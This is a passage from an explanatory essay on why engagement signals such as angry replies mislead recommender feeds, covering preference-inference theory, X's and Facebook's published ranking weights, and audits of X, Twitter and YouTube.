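Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, prove a much more general version of this point. They describe a person by a reward function and a "planner", which covers everything that connects the person's values to their behaviour, including bias and habit. Even if the learner already knows what the person would do in every situation, every possible reward function is consistent with that behaviour, because for each one there is a planner that ignores it and outputs exactly what the person does.

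Four explanations of the woman's mornings all fit her record perfectly:

| Assumed link between values and behaviour | What she values, on that assumption |
|---|---|
| She always does what she values most at that moment | Reading him and replying |
| She would behave this way whatever she valued | Possibly nothing at all |
| She always does what she values least | Not reading him |
| She acts on her values except when something makes her angry | Calm mornings, which the column spoils |

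Armstrong and Mindermann show that choosing the simplest explanation of someone's behaviour, as scientists often do when several fit equally well, doesn't reveal what that person values. They measure an explanation's simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that produces it. On this measure, the first three links in the table are among the simplest available. Reversing the sign of both the planner and the reward in any explanation also gives another that predicts identical behaviour and is about equally simple. A learner therefore can't use simplicity to distinguish a woman who values the column from one who values its absence and acts against her own values.

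These results depend on a "reasonable" programming language, and Armstrong and Mindermann concede that someone could construct a language in which they fail. The further claim that sensible explanations like the fourth are more complex than the degenerate ones is a conjecture they support with qualitative arguments. People also judge one another's preferences all the time, and often agree. Armstrong and Mindermann take this to show that people share "normative assumptions", which are beliefs about what others are likely to value and what counts as a lapse. People could not have learned these assumptions from observation alone.

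Hardly anyone would accept the third explanation of the woman's behaviour, so common sense removes a lot of the ambiguity. But it doesn't settle the choice between the first and the fourth, which a feed's designers have to make. Designers who rank by engagement adopt the first, perhaps without realising that they have made a normative assumption. One alternative is to add an anchor, a signal whose relation to value the designers are willing to treat as known.

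A recent theorem concerns users who learn from experience. Biechy, Li and colleagues (2026), in *From Observation to Intervention*, consider someone who chooses repeatedly among several options, each of which turns out well or badly with a fixed probability. A biased user misjudges the results. If she registers a good result as good with probability *u* and a bad one as good with probability *v*, an option that is really good with probability μ seems good to her with probability

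**uμ + v(1 − μ)**

Suppose a column is worth reading 40% of the time, and a reader recognises every good instalment but also mistakes a quarter of the bad ones for good. The column then seems good to her 0.4 + 0.25 × 0.6 = 55% of the time. Biechy and colleagues prove that her choices follow exactly the same pattern as those of an unbiased reader whose column really is good 55% of the time. An observer that sees only choices can do no better than guess which reader it is watching, however long it watches.

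The theorem covers biases of fixed strength. Biechy and colleagues leave open whether passive observation could detect confirmation bias, in which a person discounts bad results more heavily the more she already expects good ones, but they prove that an observer can detect it by intervening. If the observer makes an option fail many times in a row, an unbiased user gives it up, while a user with confirmation bias keeps choosing it. On a feed, the test would mean deliberately serving someone bad columns. It might also give the wrong result for a hate-reader, who could keep reading because the columns are bad.

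Hong and Bhatia (2022), in *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*, show that it is possible to construct tiny biases in behaviour that cause arbitrarily large errors in the inferred reward. Under conditions they consider reasonable, however, the error in the reward grows at most linearly with the error in the model of human behaviour. *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022) found that the Boltzmann model is robust to many kinds of misspecification, while the assumption that people choose perfectly is robust to none.

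These are good reasons to keep improving models of behaviour, but they are less reassuring when it comes to outrage clicks. The learner in the worked example underestimated the disapprovers' reply rate by a factor of thirty, and so got the direction of the evidence wrong as well as its strength.

### Modelling how choices arise

Jeon and colleagues suggest making such assumptions explicit. The designer specifies the options the person was choosing among and a "grounding", which maps each option to its outcomes. In their example, a person can switch a robot off or leave it running. Switching it off leaves the robot stationary, so the learner should infer that the person preferred this to whatever the robot was about to do.

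What a learner infers from a woman's reply to a columnist depends on how the reply is grounded, meaning which outcome she is taken to have chosen. Engagement-based ranking in effect grounds it as "more columns like this one", so a learner using the Boltzmann formula infers that she values such columns. If the designer instead grounds it as "the columnist hears an objection", the same formula leads the learner to infer that she values his hearing one, which leaves open whether she would like another column tomorrow. Some of the error therefore comes from treating a message to the columnist as a request to the feed, and not from the formula.

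A learner can just as easily be wrong about which options a person had. When someone chooses between two items in a test, the alternatives are known, but in a feed the learner has to assume them. Suppose the woman's screen shows three angry posts and she opens the mildest. A learner that treats this as a choice from everything on the platform will infer that she prefers an angry post to a gardening article she never saw. *Choice Set Misspecification in Reward Inference* (2021) found that some errors of this kind do far more damage than others. In the most extreme case, the person's choice is the worst option, by their true values, in the set the learner assumes they had, so the learner moves strongly towards the opposite of what they want.

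Jeon and colleagues also give a rule for combining several kinds of behaviour. If the signals are independent of each other once the person's values are fixed, the learner can multiply their probabilities. On a feed, this condition often fails. Suppose a learner treats a click, four minutes of reading and a reply as each favouring endorsement by 3 to 1, and multiplies them to get 27 to 1. One burst of anger could have produced all three, so the learner may have counted the same fact three times. Jeon and colleagues warn that if the model of the person is misspecified, a system that adapts may reach a worse estimate than a designer could have written by hand.

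Evans and colleagues instead build a specific human weakness, hyperbolic discounting, into the choice model. A reward that is *d* days away is worth 1/(1 + *kd*) of its full value, where *k* measures how impatient the person is. Someone who discounts this way may take $100 now over $110 tomorrow, yet prefer $110 in 31 days to $100 in 30. When the thirtieth day arrives, they change their mind and take the $100.

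Evans and colleagues simulated agents that walk around a small map to find lunch. A "naive" agent heads for a vegetarian café by the shortest route, passes a doughnut shop and gives in to temptation. A "sophisticated" agent with similar tastes foresees this and takes a longer route to avoid the shop. The researchers showed their model three lunch trips by the same agent, two ending at the doughnut shop and one at the café. The model gave a probability of 0.59 that the agent preferred the café. A model that didn't account for temptation inferred a preference for doughnuts and treated the trip to the café as noise.

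The result shows that a learner can sensibly conclude that someone's most frequent choice is not their favourite. The result is modest, though, because the model's confidence was only slightly above 50%. Of 50 people who saw the same three lunches, 54% thought the agent preferred the café, with a margin of error of 7 points, so they may have been evenly split.

The woman may take a similar detour on some mornings, skipping the app and going straight to a bookmarked page of local news because she knows what will happen if she sees the columnist. A Boltzmann learner would treat those mornings as noise, while a learner that allowed for temptation would give them extra weight as evidence of what she wants when he is not in front of her. But the platform may have no record of the mornings she stayed away.

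It also matters which weakness the learner assumes. *Human irrationality* (2021) compared learners that knew how a simulated person was irrational with learners that assumed the Boltzmann model by default. The wrong assumption harmed learning much more than the irrationality itself, which sometimes helped. One simulated person was short-sighted and walked to a nearby reward without noticing a better one further away. The Boltzmann learner wrongly concluded that the nearby reward must be almost as good as the distant one.

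There is no complete list of human weaknesses to build into a behavioural model. *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) describes making these models more realistic by adding more facts about human behaviour by hand or by learning the model from data, but notes that an attempt at the second ran into significant practical difficulties. *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (2026) points out a further problem with the Boltzmann model. Someone who followed it perfectly would need an exact estimate of how rewarding each option was, and people who are still finding out what they like do not have one.

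### A user who cannot stop

Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2022), in *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want*, apply temptation to online platforms. They begin with a party guest who has eaten nearly a whole bowl of potato chips. The host might refill the bowl because the guest evidently loves chips, while the guest hopes it will be moved away. If the bowl had held salad, refilling it would probably be fine.

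Their model divides a user into two decision-makers. System 1 is impulsive and reacts to whatever is in front of it. System 2 looks ahead, and Kleinberg and colleagues treat its preferences as the user's actual ones. The user sees a sequence of items, such as posts or videos, and four numbers determine what happens:

- *v* is the average value of an item to system 2 while it is still interested.
- *W* is the value of what the user would otherwise do in the time an item takes.
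- *q* is the probability, after each item, that system 2 is still interested. Kleinberg and colleagues call this the span of the content.
- *p* is the probability that an item hooks system 1, so that the user goes straight on to the next one. They call this moreishness.

A visit has two phases. The first lasts until system 2 has had enough. It contains at least one item, and after each item there is a probability *q* of being back at the start. Its expected length *L* therefore satisfies L = 1 + qL, which gives L = 1/(1 − q). In the second phase, system 2 would like to leave but can do so only when system 1 lets go. With probability *p* the user consumes another item and is then in the same position again. The expected length *M* satisfies M = p(1 + M), which gives M = p/(1 − p). Adding the two phases gives the expected length of the visit:

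**E[T] = 1/(1 − q) + p/(1 − p)**

Each item in the first phase is worth *v* but costs *W* in lost time, for a net gain of v − W. Items in the second phase are worth nothing to system 2 and still cost *W*. The expected utility of the visit is therefore:

**E[S] = (v − W)/(1 − q) − pW/(1 − p)**

If this comes out negative, system 2 doesn't open the app at all, and both length and utility are zero.

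Suppose W = 1, v = 1.5 and q = 0.9. The table compares a platform that makes its content increasingly moreish with one that makes its content interesting for longer.

| Content | *p* | *q* | Items per visit | Utility per visit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 0 | 0.9 | 10 | 5 |
| Somewhat moreish | 0.5 | 0.9 | 11 | 4 |
| Very moreish | 0.8 | 0.9 | 14 | 1 |
| At the limit | 5/6 | 0.9 | 15 | 0 |
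| Past the limit | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0 | 0 |
| Interesting for longer | 0 | 0.929 | 14 | 7 |

Raising *p* from 0 to 0.8 lengthens the average visit from 10 items to 14 and cuts its utility from 5 to 1. Raising *q* until visits reach 14 items increases utility to 7. A company that measures session length would record the same improvement in both cases.

The model also explains why someone might quit suddenly. At p = 5/6, the second phase lasts five items on average and lowers the user's utility by 5, which exactly cancels the gain from the first. If the content is any more moreish, the whole visit is a net loss, so system 2 stays away. A company that increased moreishness in small steps would see visits grow from 10 items to 15 and then stop altogether. Kleinberg and colleagues prove that when moreishness is the only thing a platform can vary, the setting that maximises engagement leaves the user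 with a utility of zero. This happens even though their platform is trying to make users happy, because it takes long visits as a sign that they are. Real people differ in what else they could be doing, so they would probably leave at different points rather than all at once.

More detailed data on session length would not help much, because swapping *p* and *q* leaves the whole distribution of visit lengths unchanged. With v = 3 and W = 1, a visit averages 14 items whether q = 0.9 and p = 0.8 or the reverse, but it is worth 16 in the first case and 1 in the second. A platform could work out the two numbers from its records and still not know which was interest and which was compulsion. To find out, it would need other evidence, such as how often people come back.

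Moreish content isn't always bad for people, since an item that hooks system 1 may also be more enjoyable for system 2. Suppose W = 1 and q = 0.9 again, but *v* rises with *p*, from 1.5 at *p* = 0 towards 2.5 as *p* approaches 1. Utility and engagement both rise at first, so increasing engagement over that range is good for the user. Utility peaks at about 9.7, when *p* is near 0.68 and visits last about 12 items. Engagement keeps rising until *p* is about 0.93, when visits last 24 items and utility has fallen to zero.

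Engagement can also mislead when content isn't moreish. Kleinberg and colleagues prove that if the most engaging content differs from the most useful, it must either be more moreish or have a longer span and a lower value. Their example of the second case is a long series of instructional videos where one short video would have been enough. With p = 0 and W = 1, content with span q = 0.9 and value v = 1.5 gives visits of 10 items worth 5, while content with q = 0.95 and v = 1.2 gives visits of 20 items worth only 4. If no content is very moreish and all of it is about equally valuable, maximising engagement comes close to maximising utility.

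A user who understood all this could try to retrain the feed by ignoring things she is tempted to open. In *The Burden of Interactive Alignment with Inconsistent Preferences*, Shirali (2025) extends the model to study how hard that would be. System 2 decides whether to open an item, and system 1 decides how long to stay. Suppose the woman spends four minutes on each of the columnist's pieces she opens and one minute on each local news story. If she always opens the news, a feed that maximises her time will favour it only once she opens fewer than a quarter of his columns. Each time she skips a column, she gives up whatever she would have got from it, and the benefit comes later. Shirali proves that only users who look far enough ahead find this worthwhile, and that the rest end up serving the algorithm's objective. Even a small button that takes an extra click would make it much easier for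 them to signal disinterest.

Kleinberg and colleagues leave out a lot to keep the mathematics simple. Each item is an independent draw from the same pool, so a user never reaches worse posts further down. Users don't form habits or change their tastes. The platform records only the length of the visit, not likes, replies or shares. In an appendix, they replace the sudden loss of interest with a gradual one, and the behaviour stays much the same.

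They also count system 2's preferences as the real ones, which is a normative assumption of the kind Armstrong and Mindermann describe. That assumption seems right for someone who regrets an evening of scrolling, but less obviously right for the cheerful hate-watcher, whose impulses and considered judgments may agree. *The Inversion Problem*, by Kleinberg, Ludwig and colleagues, reviews psychology research that includes cases where automatic responses serve people better than deliberate ones.

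The model describes compulsion and satiety, and must be extended to cover disapproval. The simplest extension treats anger as something that can hook system 1, so a columnist who enrages people has a high *p*. But in the model, an unwanted item in the second phase takes only the user's time, whereas an enraging column may also spoil her mood. If the spoiled mood reduces her utility by another 0.25 per item, then with W = 1, v = 1.5, q = 0.9 and p = 0.8 she loses 5 instead of 4 in the second phase, and the visit is worth nothing to her.

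The extension works for the woman if she reads the columnist because she can't stop. If she reads him to monitor him, she disapproves of every column but still values seeing it, so her disapproval should not be modeled as *p* or as a low *v*. If she replies to drive him off, much of the value comes from the reply, which the model doesn't include.

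## How angry replies shape a social media feed

On X, the woman's angry replies to the columnist can bring her more of his posts. *A Like Is Worth 0.5*, a guide to the ranking code that X published in August 2026, makes it possible to follow most of the loop:

1. When she opens the app, X gathers a few thousand posts. Some come from accounts she follows. X finds others by using a lasting profile of her and a record of what she has interacted with recently.
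2. For each post, a model called Phoenix makes about sixty predictions, such as how likely she is to like it, reply to it, copy its link or mute its author.
3. X multiplies each prediction by a fixed weight and adds up the results.
4. X adjusts the totals. A post from an account she doesn't follow keeps 75% of its score. An author's second post keeps 62.5% and the third 43.75%.
5. X selects 50 posts, removes any that fail a visibility check and shows her 35.
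6. She sees the columnist and replies. Her reply joins her recent history, so it can affect both the candidates and the predictions the next time X builds her feed.
7. When X next trains the model, her reply can serve as another example of a person like her answering a post like his.

The penalty on repeated authors limits how many of the columnist's posts she sees at once, but it doesn't apply to other columnists who write like him. A separate step marks down posts that closely resemble each other.

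A loop like this can settle down or run away, depending on how strongly each reply feeds back. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the woman sees *a* angry columns a day whatever she does, plus *b* more for each reply she wrote the day before, and that she replies to a fraction *r* of them. The daily number *N* stops changing when N = a + brN, which gives:

**N = a / (1 − br)**

With a = 2, b = 3 and r = 0.2, she ends up with five columns a day. If she replies to 30% of them instead of 20%, the number rises to 20. Once she replies to a third or more, the formula has no stable answer, and the number grows until something else limits it, such as the length of the feed or her patience. A modest change in how often people reply can therefore greatly change what they see.

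### The weights X has published

Twitter, now X, first published its ranking weights on 31 March 2023. A reply counted 27 times as much as a retweet, and a like counted half as much as a retweet, as NYU's Center for Social Media and Politics noted in *What can we learn from Twitter's open source algorithm*. The reply weight soon halved, to 13.5 in April 2023, according to a table from the software vendor PostEverywhere.

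X released new code on 20 January 2026, according to PPC Land's *X's algorithm source code drops* (2026). John Thickstun, a computer scientist at Cornell, called that version "redacted" in Engadget's *X's 'open source' algorithm isn't a win for transparency, researchers say* (2026). X released the working weights on 13 August 2026, according to Antipov's *Копирование ссылки ценнее лайка в 40 раз* (2026), whose title means "Copying a link is worth 40 times as much as a like". *X published the real rules of reach* (2026) lists all the weights.

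| Predicted action | April 2023 | August 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Like | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Repost | 1 | 1 |
| Reply | 13.5 | 5, or 20 for an original post by someone who follows the user back |
| Negative feedback, such as "not interested" | −74 | −43.2 |
| Report | −369 | −234 |

The 2023 weights may no longer apply. The August 2026 weights described the feed when X published them, but X can change them at any time. Neither is known to describe the feed in the years between.

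These weights multiply the chance that one particular viewer will act, not the number of people who have already acted. The widely shared claim that a single report cancels 468 likes, because 234 divided by 0.5 is 468, is therefore a misreading. According to a comment in the code, rare actions also need larger weights to make any difference to the score, so a reply weight ten times the like weight doesn't mean that X values replies ten times as much.

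The weights still affect how posts rank for the woman in the earlier example. She had a 1% chance of liking the column and a 20% chance of replying to it, against 30% and 4% for a friend's holiday photograph. With the April 2023 weights, the column scores 2.71 and the photograph 0.69. With the basic August 2026 weights, the scores are 1.01 and 0.35. If she and her friend follow each other, the higher reply weight raises the photograph's score to 0.95. The column then stays slightly ahead if she follows the columnist, but if she doesn't, the discount cuts its score to 0.75 and the photograph ranks higher.

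Negative feedback could change the order more easily. A predicted 2.3% chance that she would press "not interested" would be enough to cancel everything the column gained from likes and replies in the August formula. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *Twitter showed us its algorithm. What does it tell us* welcomed the high weight on negative feedback in the 2023 code, because people could improve their feeds by spending some time teaching the algorithm what they didn't want. But if a person argues with the columnist every morning and never presses the button, the model has little basis for predicting that she will.

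The same article also described it as good that Twitter seemed not to predict implicit actions such as pausing on a post, since predicting them would amplify trashy content that people can't help staring at. The August 2026 formula does predict viewing time, with a weight of 0.004 per second. Taken at face value, that weight means four minutes of furious reading would add 0.96, almost as much as the 20% chance of a reply. But *A Like Is Worth 0.5* warns that the actual contribution depends on how the model scales its predictions.

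### Facebook's angry reaction

Facebook had faced a similar problem with reactions that named an emotion. Users could respond to a post with "love", "haha", "wow", "sad" or "angry" instead of a like. Merrill and Oremus used internal documents to reconstruct how the company had weighted these reactions in *Five points for anger, one for a 'like'* (Washington Post, October 2021). From 2017, each reaction, including "angry", counted as much as five likes, because Facebook reasoned that people who reacted with an emoji were more engaged than people who pressed "like".

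Some employees suspected early on that this would favour controversial posts. By 2019, the company's data scientists had found angry reactions to be much more frequent on misinformation, toxic posts and low-quality news. Facebook lowered the weight in stages:

- In 2018, it cut the angry reaction to four likes.
- In 2020, it cut all the emoji reactions to one and a half likes.
- In September 2020, it cut the angry reaction to zero and raised "love" and "sad" to two likes.

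According to the documents, users then saw less misinformation and disturbing content, and their activity on Facebook did not fall. People used the angry button only about 429 million times a week, compared with 63 billion likes, so the company lost few signals by ignoring it.

Facebook changed the weight and observed what happened, which is better evidence of the weight's effect than a comparison of different users would be. But Facebook was judging the quality of the posts, not whether the people who pressed "angry" wanted more of them. Setting the weight to zero discards the reactions of people who shared a post's anger, like the Vlaams Belang supporters, as well as those of people who objected to the post.

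The change also didn't deal with angry comments. In *Facebook Tried to Make Its Platform a Healthier Place. It Got Angrier Instead*, Hagey and Horwitz of the Wall Street Journal reported in 2021 that the company's 2018 formula had given a like one point and a "significant" comment 30. Facebook could easily identify a click on the angry button, but it would have needed to read comments to treat hostile ones differently.

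### What X amplified in 2024

The most direct study of this problem on X is *Value misalignment in X's feed algorithm is a reflection of value tensions*, by Epstein, Jahanbakhsh and colleagues (2026). In September and October 2024, they recruited 715 active American users, with quotas for ethnicity, gender and party. Participants reported their values and installed a browser extension that recorded two feeds. The "Following" feed contained posts from accounts they followed, without personalised ranking. The "For You" feed contained posts X had selected for them.

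Epstein and colleagues described people and posts using a list of 19 values from the psychologist Shalom Schwartz, including tradition, caring, societal security and the preservation of nature. They trained a language model on human judgments to label the values each post expressed. They then estimated how much each value raised or lowered the chances that a post from a followed account would appear in the For You feed. They call this effect amplification.

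X amplified posts about conservation values, which cover tradition, rules and security (coefficient 0.133), and posts about openness to change (0.034). It demoted posts about self-enhancement (−0.036) and self-transcendence, which includes caring and concern for nature (−0.054). Among the individual values, it amplified rule conformity most (0.023), followed by societal security (0.021) and tradition (0.017), and demoted caring most (−0.012).

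The researchers used Spearman's rank correlation to compare these results with what users valued. It is 1 if two lists put the 19 values in the same order, −1 if the orders are opposite, and about 0 if they are unrelated. The values in posts from followed accounts matched users' own values moderately well, with an average correlation of 0.302. For the values that X amplified, the correlation was −0.150 (95% confidence interval −0.169 to −0.132). So people had chosen accounts that broadly matched their values, but X tended to promote the posts from those accounts that matched less well.

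| Compared with users' stated values | Democrats | Republicans |
|---|---|---|
| Posts they liked | 0.254 | 0.222 |
| Posts they reposted | 0.408 | 0.284 |
| Posts they replied to | −0.070 | 0.056 |
| Values X amplified | −0.229 | −0.041 |
| Values X amplified, in the replication | −0.199 | 0.037 |
| Values they thought X amplified | 0.031 | 0.162 |

Likes and reposts matched people's values, while replies hardly matched them for Republicans and slightly conflicted with them for Democrats. This fits the confrontation effect. Replies made up only 6.8% of the recorded actions, but the 2023 code weighted them 27 times as heavily as likes. Epstein and colleagues suggest that Democrats reply to posts that conflict with their values, and that X learns from these replies to promote more such posts.

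The evidence for a partisan difference is stronger than the evidence that X's amplification conflicts with everyone's values. The difference reappeared in a preregistered replication, but the correlation for Republicans there was slightly positive. In both samples, X's amplification was nearly unrelated to Republicans' values and clearly conflicted with Democrats'.

### Whether the replies caused the mismatch

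Epstein and colleagues observed the feeds without changing them. In their abstract, they write that misaligned engagement is "likely causing" the algorithm to learn misaligned values. In their discussion, they say only that the findings are consistent with a confrontation effect, and that future work must test the mechanism causally and with more data.

The evidence on replies is thin. The researchers recorded 961 likes, reposts and replies with value labels, from 149 people. If 6.8% were replies, there were about 65, divided between two parties. These replies came from the 24 hours after the researchers collected the feeds, so they can't have shaped those feeds. They only indicate how the same people may have behaved earlier. The 27-to-1 weighting also comes from code published more than a year earlier.

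Platform-wide popularity might explain the results even if people's own replies don't shape their feeds. The posts that drew the most engagement across X fitted Republicans' values better than Democrats'. If the ranking favours generally popular posts, Democrats will get poorly matched feeds even if they never argue with anyone. The correlations don't rule this out, because they appear to compare each person's values with amplification coefficients estimated across many users rather than separately for each person. The feed of someone who ranks caring above tradition would then appear misaligned with her values whether or not X had learned from her replies.

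The supply of posts could also matter. Epstein told 404 Media, in *X's Algorithm Feeds Off Ragebait and Impacts Democrats More, Study Finds* (2026), that there might be more right-wing content on X, or that Democrats might be more inclined to engage with posts they disagree with. A surplus of right-wing posts from strangers can't directly explain the amplification result, because that analysis covered only posts from accounts the participants followed. It could explain it indirectly, by giving Democrats more posts to object to.

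A trial summarised by Nature Asia (2026) supports part of this account. It assigned X users to either the algorithmic feed or a chronological one. The algorithmic feed showed more posts from conservatives and activists, and fewer from traditional news outlets, than the chronological feed did. This makes it harder to attribute the political tilt to users' choice of accounts, but it doesn't show that replies caused it.

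The trial also found that people on the algorithmic feed became more likely to follow conservative activists, and that switching from that feed to the chronological one did little to change whom people followed. A ranking can therefore gradually change which posts it can later select from. Researchers who then compared the two feeds would count the newly followed accounts as the user's own choice.

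Press accounts were often more definite than the paper. Engadget's headline was *Study finds X algorithm prioritizes ragebait that disproportionately impacts Democrats*, and 404 Media wrote that X's algorithm "learns what you hate and shows you more of it". But Epstein and colleagues measured values, not anger or rage bait, and a post about tradition doesn't necessarily provoke anyone. Fast Company Middle East's *Why social media algorithms feed you posts you dislike* called the heavy weight on replies a "smoking gun". Stanford HAI's *Your ‘For You’ Algorithm Disagrees With You* (2026) reported that users engage more with content they disagree with than with content they find palatable. This seems inconsistent with the paper, in which more than nine in ten recorded actions were likes or reposts, and these matched people's values. *Social media algorithms on X promote content that conflicts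 with your values* (Petrova, 2026) stayed closer to the evidence, saying that the replies "may" create a feedback loop.

The strongest support for the loop came from Nikita Bier, X's former head of product. Responding to 404 Media's article, he said that the system no longer favoured replies in that way, but confirmed that it had. He wrote that the reply predictor had been the largest contributor to people seeing rage bait, and that the company had known angry replies were causing people to see more of it. He said that X had given the predictor "a 15x boost" for friends' posts the month before, which would be July 2026, and that this had reduced rage bait by an order of magnitude.

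Bier could see internal tests that outside researchers could not, so his account of the cause deserves some credence. But he published no data with it and did not explain how X had measured rage bait. The published code also shows a smaller change than he described. It adds 15 to the usual reply weight of 5, which makes the weight for friends' posts four times as large, not fifteen.

The change promotes friends' posts above rage bait rather than discounting angry replies. Someone who has many mutual followers and often replies to them should see much less of the columnist. Someone who mostly follows journalists and politicians, few of whom follow back, would notice little difference.

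A trial could settle the question by lowering the weight given to replies for a random group of users and changing nothing else. If their feeds moved closer to their stated values, the replies would be at least partly responsible. *Engagement, user satisfaction, and the amplification of divisive content on social media* (Milli and colleagues, 2025), an earlier audit of Twitter, compared the whole engagement-based feed with a chronological one, so it could not isolate the effect of replies either.

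### Simulated viewers on YouTube

Researchers can avoid some of these difficulties by simulating users. For *YouTube Recommendations Reinforce Negative Emotions* (2025), Habib and Nithyanand created software-controlled accounts, gave each a preference for an emotion such as anger, and had it choose videos that matched. They then recorded what YouTube recommended next.

YouTube showed more videos expressing negative emotions such as anger and grievance, and placed them more prominently. The effect grew over time and carried over to other parts of the site. Unlike Epstein and colleagues, the researchers could be confident that the accounts' choices were affecting the recommendations, because they had assigned the accounts' preferences themselves.

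But the software had no values that the recommendations could conflict with, so the audit can't show whether those recommendations would suit a person who chose the same videos. The simulated viewer also continues until its program ends, even when a person might get tired, feel ashamed or close the app.

Recommendations based on the video on screen often matched the assigned emotion more closely than personalised recommendations did. So a viewer might move from one angry video to the next even if YouTube had no data about her. Clearing her history would then help less than she hoped, because the next angry video she opened would bring similar suggestions.

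### Users who know that clicks teach the feed

Many people have worked out that their clicks affect what they see, and change their behaviour accordingly. Cen, Ilyas and colleagues tested this in *Measuring Strategization in Recommendation* (2024) with a music player they built. They told some participants that the algorithm relied mainly on likes and dislikes, and others that it relied mainly on how long they listened. The first group used the like and dislike buttons 1.9 times as much as the second. In a survey afterwards, nearly half the participants said they behaved strategically on real platforms. Some said they ignored things they liked to avoid being shown too many of them.

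An action taken to influence future recommendations is partly a message to the system, so it lies somewhere between an implicit signal and explicit feedback. It is hard to distinguish from an ordinary reaction. A listener might skip a song because she dislikes it, or because she likes it but worries that the platform will play it too often.

Some people try to condemn things without promoting them. *'Networks that work too well'* (Van der Nagel, 2018) describes users who post a screenshot of an article instead of a link, so that its website gets no traffic, and users who avoid writing a person's name, a practice known as Voldemorting. Sharing a screenshot of a column still gives it an audience, but the columnist's own post gets no reply or share.

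The effect on the signal depends on which readers hold back. In an earlier example, readers who disapproved of a columnist replied to 6% of his posts and readers who endorsed him replied to 2%, so a reply was 3 to 1 evidence of disapproval. If half the disapproving readers learn not to reply at all, that group's average falls to 3%, and the evidence weakens to 1.5 to 1. If two thirds hold back, both groups reply to 2%, and a reply is not evidence either way. If four fifths hold back, the disapproving group's average falls to 1.2%, and a reply becomes evidence of endorsement.

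In that last case, a platform that had always treated replies as approval would now usually be right, but only because so many critics had stopped replying. It would still misread the critics who continued. It also couldn't detect the change from the number of replies, which would fall if readers lost interest too.

People can also give a feed misleading signals about what they want to see. Publishing the weights makes this easier, since anyone can now see that copying a link counts 40 times as much as a like, even if the link is never sent to anybody. False beliefs about the formula can distort the signal too. A user who thinks one report cancels 468 likes has a reason to report a column she merely dislikes. Her report doesn't subtract a fixed amount from the column's score, but if many people do the same, the model may learn to predict reports for posts that break no rules.

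Small groups can have a large effect on recommendations. In *Algorithmic Collective Action in Recommender Systems* (2024), Baumann and Mendler-Dünner simulated fans who agreed to insert one artist's song at carefully chosen places in their playlists. They tested the plan on a recommendation model released by a large streaming company. Groups that controlled less than 0.01% of the training data could get the song up to 40 times as many recommendations as an average song that appeared equally often in the data.

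That strategy worked partly because little-known songs appear rarely in the data, so a few additions could change what the model learned. A boycott of rage bait lacks this advantage because popular rage bait already attracts thousands of replies. If 1% of the people who reply agree to stop, the system still learns from the other 99% that such posts get replies. The people who stop may improve their own feeds, where their recent history counts for more, though Shirali's model suggests that only patient users would find this worthwhile.

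## How far engagement departs from what users say they want

A feed full of angry posts could still suit users who want angry posts. For *Engagement, user satisfaction, and the amplification of divisive content on social media*, Milli and colleagues examined whether this was true of 806 American Twitter users in February 2023. A browser extension collected the first ten tweets that Twitter's algorithm had selected for each person and covered the page so that they couldn't read them yet. The researchers also collected the ten newest tweets from accounts the person followed. Participants then went through both sets in random order. For each tweet, they judged the author's emotions, reported their own, and said whether they wanted to be shown tweets like it.

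The table shows how the algorithm's tweets differed from the chronological ones, in standard deviations, a measure of how much the answers normally vary. By a common rule of thumb, a difference of 0.2 is small and 0.5 is medium.

| What participants reported | Algorithm compared with chronological order |
|---|---|
| Anger expressed in the tweet | +0.47 |
| Anger expressed, political tweets only | +0.75 |
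| Anger felt by the reader | +0.27 |
| Hostility to the opposing political side (out-group animosity) | +0.24 |
| Reader's feelings about their own out-group | −0.17 |
| Wanting to see tweets like this | +0.06 |
| Wanting to see tweets like this, political tweets only | −0.18 |

The tweets Twitter's algorithm chose were angrier than those in the chronological feed and left people feeling worse about the other political side, yet people wanted them slightly more overall. Only its political tweets were wanted less than those in the chronological feed. The algorithm must therefore have either chosen non-political tweets that people wanted more or chosen fewer political ones. Twitter's experiments had shown that people spent more time on the site with the algorithmic feed. Engagement and stated preference therefore both favored that feed overall but disagreed about political tweets, and neither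 difference in stated preference was large.

Participants reported their feelings about the other side straight after each tweet, so the −0.17 describes an immediate reaction. Milli and colleagues mention a study of Facebook and Instagram that found no significant effect of ranking on hostility between the parties over periods of two weeks to three months.

The audit compared two rankings but did not match each person's clicks and replies with their answers, so it can't show how often people reply to a tweet and then say they didn't want it. Some hate-readers would also find the question hard to answer. If someone monitors one columnist, "tweets like" his could mean his own tweets or those of his imitators. The sample was also younger and more Democratic than Twitter users overall.

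### A feed ranked by stated preference

Milli and colleagues used the same answers to simulate a different feed. They scored each tweet 1 if the person wanted more like it, −1 if they did not, and 0 if they were indifferent. The new timeline consisted of the ten highest-scoring tweets out of about twenty, with ties broken at random. It contained less anger, sadness, anxiety, partisanship and hostility than the algorithm's timeline.

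Nearly all of the drop in hostility came from fewer attacks on the user's own party. A Democrat's simulated feed, for example, would typically contain fewer tweets from Republicans and fewer attacks on Democrats, but about the same proportion of attacks on Republicans. The simulated feeds also made no significant difference to how people felt about either party. People seem to object to hostility mainly when it targets their own side, which fits the finding that Belgian far-right supporters pressed "angry" on posts they agreed with. A feed built on stated preferences could therefore still contain plenty of outrage.

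The simulation used only about twenty tweets per person, half of them chosen by the engagement algorithm. These may have included few civil tweets from the other side, which people might have welcomed. The tilt towards the reader's own side also depended on how the researchers broke ties, which are common when there are only three possible answers. When they broke ties in favour of tweets without out-group hostility, the feed became much less hostile and no longer increased exposure to the reader's own side.

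Earlier research on Facebook found the opposite for race and religion. Ranking by engagement increased people's exposure to their own group, and ranking by stated preference reduced it. Milli and colleagues suggest that favouring one's own party may be partly a considered preference rather than a reflex.

*Understanding the Gap Between Stated and Revealed Preferences in News Curation* (Kim, Buntain and Ciampaglia, 2026), a smaller study of 20 Americans aged 19 to 24, found no narrowing of political exposure. In a survey, participants spent one minute with an imitation feed of eight real Facebook posts, half from reliable outlets, fact-checkers and science pages, and half from unreliable, conspiracy or highly partisan sources. They then divided ten coins among eight other posts of the same kinds, according to how much similar content they wanted in an ideal feed. They gave significantly more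 coins to the high-quality sources, but had engaged with them no more than with the low-quality ones.

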